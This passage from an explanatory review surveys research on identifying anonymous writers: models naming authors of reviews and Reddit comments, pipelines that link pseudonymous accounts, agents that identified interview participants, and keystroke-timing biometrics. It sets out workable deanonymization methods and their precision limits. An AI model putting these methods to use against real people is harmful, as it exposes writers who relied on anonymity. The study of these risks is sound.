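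Järviniemi also submitted a single bland sentence about a topic that had come up in a conversation with the writer's mother. When Claude agreed to guess, its most common answer seemed to be Scott Alexander. When a text contains almost no evidence about who wrote it, the model falls back on its prior, the probabilities it would assign to candidates before reading the text. This prior favors well-known bloggers from the "rationalist" community around LessWrong. The model therefore needs less evidence to name people from that community, who are also the most likely to try the experiment and write about it.

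The prompt can also narrow the set of candidates. In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), the programmer Patrick Stevens got Claude to name him from a description of a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had published almost nothing about. But his prompt introduced the description by telling Claude that it had repeatedly identified him from his published writing. Stevens could not get Claude to name him from that introduction alone, so the description must have helped, but the introduction had already ruled out everyone who doesn't publish.

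These reports show that a model can sometimes name the author of a new, short text, but not how often. Nobody counted the people who tried it, got the wrong name and wrote nothing about it, and Järviniemi himself calls the published cases unrepresentative.

### A test on 18,677 texts

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provided the missing data on how often models succeed. In each trial, a model received one text and a prompt asking it to list its observations, name the author and state its confidence. It had no web search or other tools, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. The researchers removed bylines, usernames and similar giveaways, but left in most references to the author's own work. They ran the main tests through APIs to prevent the leak that had worried Piper. In an early trial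 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that this person had written.

A model might also have seen the text in training, with the author's name attached. To rule this out, the researchers used only private or very recent texts. The largest set consists of 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 reviewers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Peer reviews are experts' reports on whether a paper deserves publication. The conference never published these reviews or revealed who wrote them. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had access because he had co-chaired the conference program, and he ran that part of the study alone. Six other researchers contributed 398 of their own private reviews.

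The recent texts all appeared online after September 22, 2026. They were 1,559 journal reviews with named reviewers, 120 papers on language processing, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words. The table gives the percentage of texts whose author each model named correctly. For papers, naming any one author counted as correct.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
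|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 22.3 | 37.7 | not run | 5.4 |
| Six researchers' private reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 9.3 | 40.7 | 40.3 | 2.5 |
| Papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 22.5 | 31.7 | 31.9 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 22.8 | 18.7 | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 5.3 |
| Journal reviews, all | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 13.0 | 16.9 | 18.8 | 5.7 |
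| Journal reviews, without those flagged as AI-written | 789 | 39.3 | 28.4 | 24.1 | 30.7 | 34.5 | 9.9 |

The majority baseline, which gives the same name every time, is close to zero here because the average ICML reviewer wrote four or five of the 15,136 reviews. Fable 5.2's score of 55.4% allows for shortened first names and missing middle names. It falls to 50.1% if the name has to match exactly.

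Memorization can't easily explain the ICML result, because the reviews had never been public. The models must have recognized the reviewers from their other writing, such as their papers. Some of the recent texts could in principle have entered the last stages of Fable 5.2's training. Its main training data end in June 2026, but Anthropic released it after the researchers had finished collecting the texts. Opus 5.5, however, was public before any of them appeared, and it still named an author for 35% of the papers and the account behind 17% of the Reddit comments.

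Fable 5.2 traced nearly twice as many Reddit comments to their authors as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. Fable 5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting, but that probably explains little of the gap. In a separate test on accounts that Opus 5.5 was at least somewhat familiar with, raising its reasoning effort from medium to high improved its score by only half a point.

The two rows for journal reviews differ because Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged about half of these reviews. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of the flagged ones.

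The 31% is not a good estimate of the risk to someone who comments on Reddit once a month. The researchers picked 32 forums where they expected long posts, most of them about programming, science or other academic subjects. Prolific commenters, who are easier to recognize, also supplied more of the comments. Fable 5.2 named 26% of the individual users at least once.

### Whom the models can name

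Outsiders can't look up how much of a person's writing a commercial model was trained on, so Desai and colleagues used the model's own estimate as a stand-in. In a separate request, they gave the model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They did this twice and averaged the answers. This *familiarity* rating predicted well whom the model could identify.

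Opus 5.5 named the writer for 40 of the 71 stories whose authors it rated 1.5 or above, but for only one of the 135 whose authors it rated lower. On Reddit, it named the account that wrote the comment for 173 of the 397 comments from accounts it rated 1.5 or above, and for 35 of the 840 from accounts it rated lower. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right 76% of the time for reviewers it rated 3 and never for those it rated 0.

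The models almost never name unfamiliar people, at least from a single text. The main exception is a small sample of reviews for the *Nature* family of journals, in which Opus 5.5 named 6 of 16 reviewers with familiarity ratings below 1.5. A rating below 1.5 can still mean some familiarity, and in a narrow specialty a little may be enough to identify a reviewer.

Opus 5.5's ratings of how familiar it was with story writers also predicted which of them another company's model could name, which suggests that the ratings don't just reflect a quirk of Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon named 37 of the 70 writers whom Opus 5.5 rated as familiar, but only 1 of the other 133. The most likely reason is that both companies trained on much of the same public text.

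Familiarity is also different from professional standing. For ICML reviewers, the number of papers and citations had only weak correlations (0.13 and 0.11) with how often Fable 5.2 recognized the person. The correlation was 0.31 for a count of how often the reviewer's name appears near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. On Reddit, nobody needs to be known by their real name at all. What counts there is how much an account has posted, as these figures for activity in the same forum over twelve months show:

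| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2, % right | Opus 5.5, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1 | 18.4 |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6 | 29.0 |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9 | 36.0 |

Familiarity still predicted identification better than posting count did. If you pick one account that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it didn't, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time and the higher posting count about 78% of the time. One reason may be that companies don't train on all forums equally. Fable 5.2 named the author of 79% of comments in a C++ forum but only 13% in an anthropology forum. Desai and colleagues suspect that AI companies favor programming forums because they help models learn to code.

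The same gradient is steeper in fiction. Fable 5.2 named the writer of each of the 34 stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, compared with 4% of stories by authors without a profile there. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior of the six researchers who donated private reviews, but 23% of those by the other four.

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, with about thirty stories in each group. Some of this difference may be because established authors publish more novel excerpts, which tend to be long. Among the private reviews, Fable 5.2 recognized the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, the much shorter summaries in which a senior researcher weighs the other reviewers' opinions. The study did not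 test texts as short as a two-line question to a chatbot. For those, the evidence is still Järviniemi's thirty trials, in which the right name came second.

More reasoning helps most with people who are only slightly familiar to the model. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated "a little familiar", its accuracy was 8% at the lowest reasoning effort, 18% at high effort and 38% at the maximum. For very familiar accounts, it stayed between 88% and 90% at every setting. For unfamiliar accounts, it was zero until the maximum setting, where it reached 8%. The "a little familiar" group contained only 19 accounts, but Opus 5.5 improved in the same way, from 11% to 34%. The main test ran Fable 5.2 at high effort, so an observer using the maximum could probably identify more people than the main test did.

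A model that can recognize a person by their writing habits can also reproduce those habits to some extent. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, with the forum each belonged to, and asked for two imitation comments per account. They then asked the same model who had written the imitations. Among accounts that were familiar to the model and whose real comments it had also recognized, it named the target for at least one of the two imitations in 45% of cases. It never did so for accounts that were neither familiar nor recognized. Because the same model wrote and judged the comments, nobody yet knows whether they would fool a human reader.

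### How much is style and how much is subject?

A model could name some authors just by knowing who works on what. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers that Pangram had classed as human-written. They first asked Opus 5.5 to name a junior and a senior researcher who work on each paper's problem. It named one of the paper's actual authors in 12% of cases when given five topic keywords, and in 53% when given the title and abstract. They then gave it the main text and asked who wrote it, again allowing two guesses, and it named an actual author in 76% of cases.

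Much of a model's skill at identifying who wrote a paper therefore comes from knowledge of the field, as long as the model has a full description of the work instead of a few keywords. The further rise from 53% to 76% doesn't measure style, because the main text also contains detailed arguments and references to the authors' earlier papers. The rise also amounts to only about eight papers.

Journal reviews make a better comparison, because the reviewer didn't choose what the paper was about. On a set of 789 reviews, Opus 5.5 guessed the reviewer correctly 2.0% of the time when given the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28.4% of the time when given the review. Nearly all the identifying evidence was therefore in what the reviewer wrote, although that includes opinions and expertise as well as phrasing. In one review for *Nature Sustainability*, the reviewer described themselves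 as "primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable 5.2 named them correctly, citing that phrase, a specialist argument about economic growth and happiness, British spelling and faintly non-native syntax.

Reviewers sometimes reveal who they are by citing their own papers, as happened in 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those reviews and 17% of the others. This gap overstates the effect of self-citation, because Pangram had flagged about half of the reviews without one as AI-written. Leaving out the flagged reviews raises Gemini 4 Argon's score on reviews without self-citations from 12.5% to 24.6%, still far below its 76.4% on reviews with them. Self-citations are rare, so they account for only about a quarter of Fable 5.2's correct answers on journal reviews.

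None of these checks cover the ICML reviews, because Daumé's ethics approval didn't extend to further experiments on them. The causes of the study's largest result are therefore the least clear. Many ICML reviewers may have cited themselves or argued for their favorite methods.

The best evidence that style matters comes from texts on subjects the author isn't known for, like Piper's film review and Stevens's text about a jiu-jitsu move. Järviniemi shortened a 500-word essay from the end until Claude stopped recognizing him. Removing one sentence, about his worry that others would dismiss an idea, lowered the score from 6 out of 12 to 0. The sentence contained no biographical facts, but he had searched for the cut that made the difference, so the drop looks larger than it would for a cut chosen in advance. In the larger study, rewriting texts to disguise their style lowered accuracy, but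 not to near zero, which is consistent with models using both style and content.

The models' explanations don't reliably show how they identified a writer. In the ICML test, Fable 5.2 referred more often to earlier research and technical reasoning when its answer was right, and to the general format of a review when it was wrong. But when Claude correctly identified Piper from a film review, it gave as a reason that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement she has written about, famously love the film, which Piper doubts.

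### Acting only on the confident answers

If the model's confidence is informative, an observer with many anonymous texts can keep only its most confident guesses. The table shows how well this would have worked on the public texts (the stories, papers, Reddit comments and journal reviews together). All figures are percentages.

| Model | All answers: right | Answers with stated confidence of 25% or more | Of those, right | All answers: wrong with stated confidence of 80% or more |
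|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 86.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 76.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7 | 28.7 | 52.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8 | 26.7 | 52.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9 | 16.0 | 52.2 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4 | 72.0 | 7.4 | 5.1 |

If an observer takes 1,000 such texts and keeps only the answers Fable 5.2 gives with at least 25% confidence, about 250 names remain, of which about 217 are right. Precision is therefore 87% and recall is 22%. Only about 7% of the other 750 answers are right, so the observer loses little by ignoring them. The observer can use the model's confidence to tell fairly well which answers to trust, even though its overall accuracy is only 27%.

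A model is *well calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Fable 5.2 is underconfident. Its stated confidence averaged 17.5%, but its accuracy was 27.0%, and answers it gave with a confidence of 25% or more were usually correct. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is overconfident. It stated a confidence of at least 25% for most of its answers and was nearly always wrong, so its confidence doesn't help an observer and could harm the people it names.

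Another check is to ask the model the same question several times. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same name every time for 404 of them, and that name was right for 310 (77%). When its answer changed between runs, it usually went from one wrong name to another. But repetition can't catch every mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 named Kaj Sotala so often that more trials would only have made that wrong answer look more reliable.

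The 87% precision also depends on who wrote the texts. Suppose an employer collects 1,000 anonymous complaints from staff, most of whom have published nothing. For illustration, assume the share of recognizable writers is a tenth of what it was in the study, while confident mistakes are just as common. The model would then name about 22 writers correctly and 33 wrongly, a precision of 40%. But many of the wrong names would belong to people who have never worked there, and the employer could rule those out by checking the staff list.

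## Can people the model does not know be identified too?

If the observer has a list of candidates and some writing by each, or can find it on the web, the model doesn't need to have learned anything about the author in training, because it can compare the texts. Account linking works this way, as with the message about the skip and the forum account that complained about the same skip.

A human reader can easily compare two accounts, but a large forum has tens of thousands. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov automated the comparison for film ratings, matching supposedly anonymous Netflix customers to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method needed structured lists of titles, scores and dates, which ordinary posts don't provide. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) avoid this limitation by having language models read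 the posts.

### From posts to a match

Their system first summarizes everything the target account has posted as a short profile of its owner, with details such as job, city, hobbies and opinions. It does the same for every candidate. It then converts each profile into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and shortlists the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the target's.

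This search takes little compute but is imprecise. In one test, it ranked the right candidate first for only about 60% of targets, but in the top fifteen for about 80%. So a language model compares the target with the shortlisted candidates and picks the best match. Finally, the system estimates how reliable that match is and gives no name if the estimate falls below a threshold the observer chooses. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong names but also fewer right ones.

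Most of the identifying evidence comes from what people write about, and style matters less than in traditional stylometry. Each step in identifying someone resembles harmless work, such as summarizing a profile, so AI companies would find this misuse hard to spot.

### Three tests with known answers

To score the system, the researchers needed pairs of accounts known to belong to the same person, and they didn't want to unmask anyone to get them. For one test, they found 987 people whose page on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, linked to their profile on the professional network LinkedIn. They deleted names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The system then had to find each person's LinkedIn profile among about 89,000.

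The other two tests split each Reddit account in two. One used 9,781 people who had posted both in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts. The profiles contained only opinions about films. The other test divided people's comments into an earlier and a later part, leaving out a year in between so that the same news wouldn't come up in both. It had 5,000 targets and 10,000 candidates.

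For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix method, which counts the features that two accounts share and gives rare ones more weight because they carry more bits of identifying information. In the Hacker News test, it could use 332 features, such as employers, cities and programming languages. In the test that split accounts by date, it could use only the forums each person had posted in.

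| Test | Candidates | New system, recall at 90% precision | New system, recall at 99% precision | Netflix method, recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit, earlier to later | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

In the paper's main result, the system reached up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with almost zero recall for the older method. At that rate, out of 1,000 targets, the system would correctly identify 680, name the wrong account for about 76 and give no answer for the other 244. Every target in these tests had a matching account in the pool.

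The older method is better than its "almost zero" result suggests. It ranked the right Hacker News account first for 5.1% of the LinkedIn profiles, but its scores couldn't separate those successes from its many failures, so no threshold gave high precision. It also does well on the kind of data it was designed for. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used the Netflix ratings to test whether people could be found in a pool of 1,000 from a few of their ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered. Given eight ratings, the classical method found at least 98% of people and GPT-5 found 99%. Given two, the classical method found 56% to 60%, GPT-5 found 79% and Claude 4.5 found only 53%. A language model can help somewhat when the data are sparse, but the bigger change is that language models let an observer search ordinary prose.

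People who have written more are much easier to identify. In the film test, nearly half the targets had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts, and the system found 3.1% of them at 90% precision. Among the 241 people with ten or more films in common, it found 48.1%. The test that split accounts by date included only people who had posted at least 200 comments over three years or more, so its 67% result is weak evidence of how often the system could identify someone with a dozen posts.

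That score also depended on handling thousands of targets at once. The system decided which matches to trust by comparing its proposed matches with one another and ranking them by plausibility. Someone looking for one particular person would have no other matches to compare. Without the ranking step, recall at 90% precision was 47.8%.

### Larger pools and missing matches

A bigger pool contains more people who happen to resemble the target. Lermen and colleagues measured the effect of pool size by repeating the Hacker News test with smaller pools. The table shows recall at 90% precision, with and without a language model to compare the shortlisted candidates.

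| Candidates | Search and comparison | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (projected) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (projected) | 27.4% | 0% |

The projections for the full system come from fitting a straight line to the measured results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

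Each tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowers the success rate by about nine percentage points. This decline is slow, so a large site offers less protection than its size suggests. An observer can often shrink the pool as well. Someone who knows the writer's employer or home town may have only a few thousand candidates to consider.

The projection to 100 million is much less secure, because it covers a pool more than a thousand times larger than any the researchers tested. A similar projection for the Reddit histories, 35% recall among a million candidates, rests on three pool sizes. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) developed a more careful way to forecast from small tests, a two-parameter statistical model described in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. Even the measured figures are unstable at the strictest setting, 99% precision, where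 the paper that makes the projections reports a recall for the full pool of 45.1% in one place and 33.0% in another. That precision allows only four or five wrong names, so a couple of mistakes can change the recall substantially.

In practice, many targets won't have a matching account at all. Let π be the share of targets who do. Let T be the share of those people whom the system names correctly, W the share of them whom it names wrongly, and F the share of everyone else for whom it gives any name. Then

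precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

As π shrinks, the last term dominates and precision falls sharply unless F is very small. Lermen and colleagues nevertheless report that a version of their system still had a recall of about 9% at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match.

The test was too small to establish that. When matches are this rare, a system with 9% recall can wrongly name only about one target per million if its results are to be trusted, and the test included only 5,000 targets without a match. A system that made no mistakes on those could still have an error rate of one in 5,000. At that rate, out of ten million targets it would name 90 people correctly and about 2,000 wrongly, a precision of 4%. The result does suggest that some people stand out so clearly that the system can find them with very few false alarms, but it doesn't show that an observer could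 search a whole population and trust the names.

### Were the test accounts too easy?

The people in the Hacker News test had linked their profiles to their real names. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* objected that such users weren't trying to stay anonymous and would be less careful about what they revealed. Deleting the link afterwards still leaves years of posts about a named employer, which someone guarding a pseudonym might never have mentioned.

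Lermen and colleagues accept most of this. They split Reddit accounts in two partly to avoid the problem, since those tests could include people who had never revealed their names. But two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's public and secret accounts.

Their main reply is that the bias affects recall much more than it increases wrong identifications. A careful user reveals less, so the system should more often give no answer, but they see no reason for it to name the wrong person more often. They conclude that any name the system does give is likely to be right in any setting.

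This is true only if the observer sets a strict threshold. Suppose, as in the example of the anonymous staff complaints, that right names become ten times rarer than in the Hacker News test while wrong ones stay as common. For 1,000 careful users, the 90% setting would then give 54 right names and 60 wrong ones. The 99% setting would give 45 right and 5 wrong, so 90% of the names would still be right. An observer using the stricter setting could therefore rely on the answers but would identify fewer than one in twenty careful users.

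The models may also have recognized some of these people from training, which Desai and colleagues showed they can do from a single text. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have trained on Reddit and Hacker News, though not on LinkedIn profiles. They argue that memory can't fully explain their results, because their system did better when the models reasoned for longer. That argument is weak, since longer reasoning also helped the models in Desai and colleagues' study name authors from memory. A better reason to doubt that the models relied on memory is that, in the test that split accounts by date, the model choosing between candidates saw only lists of traits, such as a city, a job and some hobbies, not the original posts.

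### Scientists in Anthropic's interviews

Some studies have tried the same approach on people whose names the publisher had actually withheld. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they used AI at work. The participants included 125 scientists, who each described a recent research project. Anthropic had removed some identifying details from the transcripts.

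Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model with web search to look for the research the scientists had described. Of the 125 transcripts, 24 mentioned at least one published work, and the model found the work for six of those 24. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than half a dollar. Finding a publication doesn't always identify the speaker, because a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. But some of the six works were dissertations, which have a single author.

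Lermen and colleagues ran their own web-searching agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, but the researchers rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. The remaining nine are 27% of the 33 they tried and 7% of all 125 scientists. Ko and colleagues confirmed six in a separate attempt. They couldn't tell whether these were the same six that Li had found, because neither team disclosed identities.

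The researchers had no list of the speakers' real names to check these counts against, so they compared transcripts with the candidates' publications and judged whether they fit. Li checked seven matches that the model had rated "very high" and accepted six. The project in the seventh transcript seemed to be still under review, so there was no paper to confirm it against. This kind of check can rule out a candidate who clearly doesn't fit, but it may not distinguish the speaker from a colleague on the same project. A few of the accepted names could therefore be wrong, and the 82% precision that Lermen and colleagues report for their agent is an estimate.

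When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the company hasn't published the full consent process, and in its script for interviews with the general workforce, it had assured people that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Some scientists had criticized colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills.

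Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish detailed accounts of the work they talk about. Other people have to be matched through other sources. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 40 search histories from the logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They chose histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded people who had searched for their own names. The agent used sources such as business registers and professional directories, and identified ten people whose identities the researchers could corroborate.

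The same team also ran the agent on 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked, and it named one person. That conversation came from the researchers' own group, which had at most twelve users, so they could confirm that the name belonged to a member. This person, too, had published research, and the clues in the conversation included an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the dates of various events. Most of the other conversations contained only enough information to suggest a broad group.

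Reddit users are also easier to identify when their accounts reveal more about their work. When Lermen and colleagues removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 25 people who posted in academic forums, their agent found 13 of them on the open web and named five wrongly. Of 36 people who had asked for career advice in a software forum, it found nine and named one wrongly. Many of the people seeking career advice had discussed software without mentioning an employer or a project.

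### Linking one anonymous text to another

Even when every text in a pool is anonymous, linking two texts by the same author can help identify that person. A reviewer who hides their identity in one report may reveal it in another. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, tested this kind of linking on anonymous peer reviews from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Their pools held between 27,095 and 75,501 reviews, depending on the year. For each target review, an embedding search first narrowed the pool. A language model then read the remaining reviews in small groups, kept those it judged most likely to share the target's author, and repeated the process with new groups until about twenty were left.

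Only the reviewers knew which reviews they had written, so nine volunteers submitted 25 of their own and reported which of the results were also theirs. Another review by the same person appeared in the top five results in 28% of cases and in the top twenty in 44%. A random list of twenty would include one about 0.1% of the time. These reviewers had been writing anonymously, so the test is more realistic than one that removes the names from accounts. But the 44% is only 11 of 25 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%.

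A top-twenty list is also much weaker evidence than a single confident match. The system always returns a list, and the list counts as a success even if nineteen of its reviews are by other people. An observer would need another clue to pick out the right one.

The system scored higher on public collections of blog posts and of emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. Its top twenty results included another text by the same author for 94% of blog posts and 88% of emails. The task was easier because each of the 1,500 bloggers had ten posts in the collection and each of the 174 email writers had fifty messages. Even a random list of twenty emails would include one of the writer's 49 others about 11% of the time.

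Chatbot sessions can also be linked to the same person, even if the user never logs in. In *The Chatbot Knows It's You*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,755 conversations by 442 people from a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They trained a system to decide whether two conversations came from the same user, based on their content, writing style, the pattern and timing of the exchange, and the personality the text suggested. In the hardest version of the task, a person's two conversations were about different topics, such as money and cooking.

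The researchers measured success by AUC, which is the chance that a random pair from the same user gets a higher score than a random pair from different users. Guessing gives 50%. On the hardest version of the test, the system reached 92% using the users' messages and 89% using only the chatbot's replies. A reply tends to repeat the subject of the question and pick up some of the user's manner, so deleting the users' messages from the logs but keeping the replies doesn't make the sessions anonymous.

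An AUC of 92% for pairs is far from enough to find one person's sessions reliably in a large log. If the system wrongly linked 1% of pairs from different users, comparing one session with 10,000 from other people would produce about 100 false links. The risk of identification is greater when there are few users, for instance when one firm runs both the medical and the legal chatbot for a small town. Conversations with fewer than four exchanges carried almost no usable signal, so the researchers left them out. Creative writing and role-play were among the easiest to link, while requests for technical help, which most people write in much the same way, were among the hardest.

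## What do typing rhythm and reply times reveal?

Two people who send a chatbot the same words will type them with different timing, which a program can measure in milliseconds. *Dwell time* is how long a key stays down. *Flight time* is the gap between one key and the next. Some researchers measure flight time from the release of the first key to the press of the second, and others measure it from press to press, so flight times for the same typing can differ between papers.

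Suppose someone types "mum". They press the first *m* at 0 milliseconds and release it at 95, press the *u* at 140 and release it at 220, and press the second *m* at 310. The dwell times are 95 milliseconds for the first *m* and 80 for the *u*. The flight times are 45 and 90 if measured from release to press, or 140 and 170 from press to press. One short word reveals very little, but a sentence provides dozens of these measurements.

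### From key presses to a stored profile

In *TypeNet*, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to compare people's typing. For each key, the network receives five numbers: the dwell time, three versions of the gap to the next key, and a code for the key itself. A sample of 50 keys therefore gives 250 numbers, which the network reads in order and converts into a vector of 128 numbers.

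Training uses pairs of typing samples and gradually adjusts the network's settings until two samples by the same person produce vectors that are close together and samples by different people produce vectors that are far apart. The network learns a general way of comparing typists, so it can also compare people who weren't in the training data.

A person's stored profile consists of the vectors from a few earlier samples. When a new sample arrives, the system measures the distance from its vector to each of the G stored vectors and takes the average:

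score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_G) / G

If the score is below a threshold, the system accepts that the same person typed the new sample.

The data came from a website where 168,000 volunteers memorized short English sentences and typed them. With five stored samples of 50 keys each, TypeNet had an equal error rate of 4.8% among 1,000 people it hadn't trained on. With one stored sample the rate was 7.56%, and with ten it was 3.73%. Making the samples longer than 70 keys hardly helped. The message about the skip is long enough for two 50-key samples.

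Raising the number of people from 1,000 to 100,000 increased the error rate by less than 5% of its original value. Earlier studies had tested at most a few hundred people, so this was the first good evidence that the method works on a large population.

### How well it works on everyday typing

*KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared benchmark, built from the same website's data, on which researchers have since compared their systems. The top system in its ranking was Type2Branch (González, Stragapede and colleagues, 2024). It uses dwell and flight times much as TypeNet does, and also compares them with the timings an average typist would produce for the same keys.

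The table gives equal error rates. Some tests used one threshold for everyone, and others chose the best threshold for each person.

| System and people tested | Text | One threshold for all | Best threshold for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeNet, 1,000 people | Memorized sentences | not given | 4.8% |
| Type2Branch, 15,000 people on computers | Memorized sentences | 3.33% | 0.77% |
| Type2Branch, 5,000 people on phones | Memorized sentences | 3.61% | 1.03% |
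| Type2Branch, 10 people on computers | Free text | not given | 9.10% |

The last column is too optimistic because the benchmark's evaluators chose each person's threshold using the same scores they then used to count errors. A real observer would have to set the threshold beforehand, so 3.33% is the better guide.

The same problem affects the much lower equal error rate of 0.0186% that Momeni and BabaAli (2023) report in *Free-text Keystroke Authentication using Transformers*, using data from the same website. Their tables show that this rate required ten stored samples and a threshold chosen for each person from the test results. With one threshold for everyone, the rate was 0.1342%, about seven times as high, and it was 0.1754% with five stored samples, as on the benchmark. That is still only about a nineteenth of Type2Branch's rate, and the choice of threshold can't explain the difference.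 The two tests selected and paired their samples differently, which may account for some of it. Momeni and BabaAli tested on only this dataset and recommend trying others, so 0.0186% shouldn't be taken as the error rate for ordinary typing.

A more serious weakness of all these tests on memorized sentences is that each person typed every sentence in one sitting, on one device. A system could do well partly by recognizing the keyboard, or how the person happened to be typing that day. People also type a sentence they have just memorized more steadily than one they are making up.

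Error rates are much higher for free text, where people choose their own words. Type2Branch's error rate was 9.10%, about twelve times its rate on the benchmark with the same kind of threshold, even though it was trained further on the new data and had ten stored samples per person. The test had only ten people, so the figure is imprecise, but *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) reports that a newer system had a similar equal error rate on free text, 10.05%. When that system's threshold let in 5% of impostors, it recognized 83.53% of genuine users.

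Profiles also go out of date. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, had 85 people type the same 40 passwords every week for eight weeks. Depending on the method, the equal error rate was 14.6% to 27.2% when the stored and new samples came from the same week, and 25.5% to 37.1% when they were seven weeks apart. Passwords of 6 to 12 characters provide much less data than a chat message, so these rates don't apply to chatbots, but the drift probably does. A company could counter the drift by updating the profile each time the person logs in, but someone trying to match a new account to one abandoned months ago couldn't do this.

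### Checking one person or searching for one

An equal error rate describes a single comparison. A bank needs only one comparison when a customer logs in, because the customer claims to be a particular person. An observer who wants to know which of many users typed a message has to make a comparison for every user.

False matches therefore add up, as they do when an observer links chat sessions. If a system wrongly matches 2% of strangers, a search through 100,000 people's profiles will produce about 2,000 false matches. TypeNet's error rate per comparison stayed almost the same as the number of people grew to 100,000, so its false matches would still grow in proportion to the number of people.

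The table applies Type2Branch's results on computer keyboards to a search through 100,000 profiles, at three thresholds:

| Share of strangers wrongly matched | False matches among 100,000 | Chance of matching the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10,000 | 99.5% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 88% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 56% |

Typing rhythm alone therefore can't identify someone in a large population, but it can narrow the search a lot. At a 1% false-match rate, a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.88 / 0.01 = 88, or about 6.5 bits. If the IP address also places the typist in a town with 500 users, only about five of them will match by mistake.

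Typing rhythm may be enough to identify someone within a small group. On computer keyboards, Type2Branch picked out a person's own sample from among 20 by other people 98% of the time. The figure would be lower for free text typed on different days. Still, a company could plausibly tell which member of a family is using a shared account.

### Age, sex and health

There is much less evidence that typing reveals traits than that it reveals identity. Stragapede and colleagues cite earlier studies that predicted people's sex, age, emotions and native language from typing, but their own benchmark provides only indirect evidence. Half of the benchmark's impostors matched the sex and age group of the person they were compared with, and half differed in both. If a system's scores reflect age and sex, it will rate impostors from the same group as more similar to that person.

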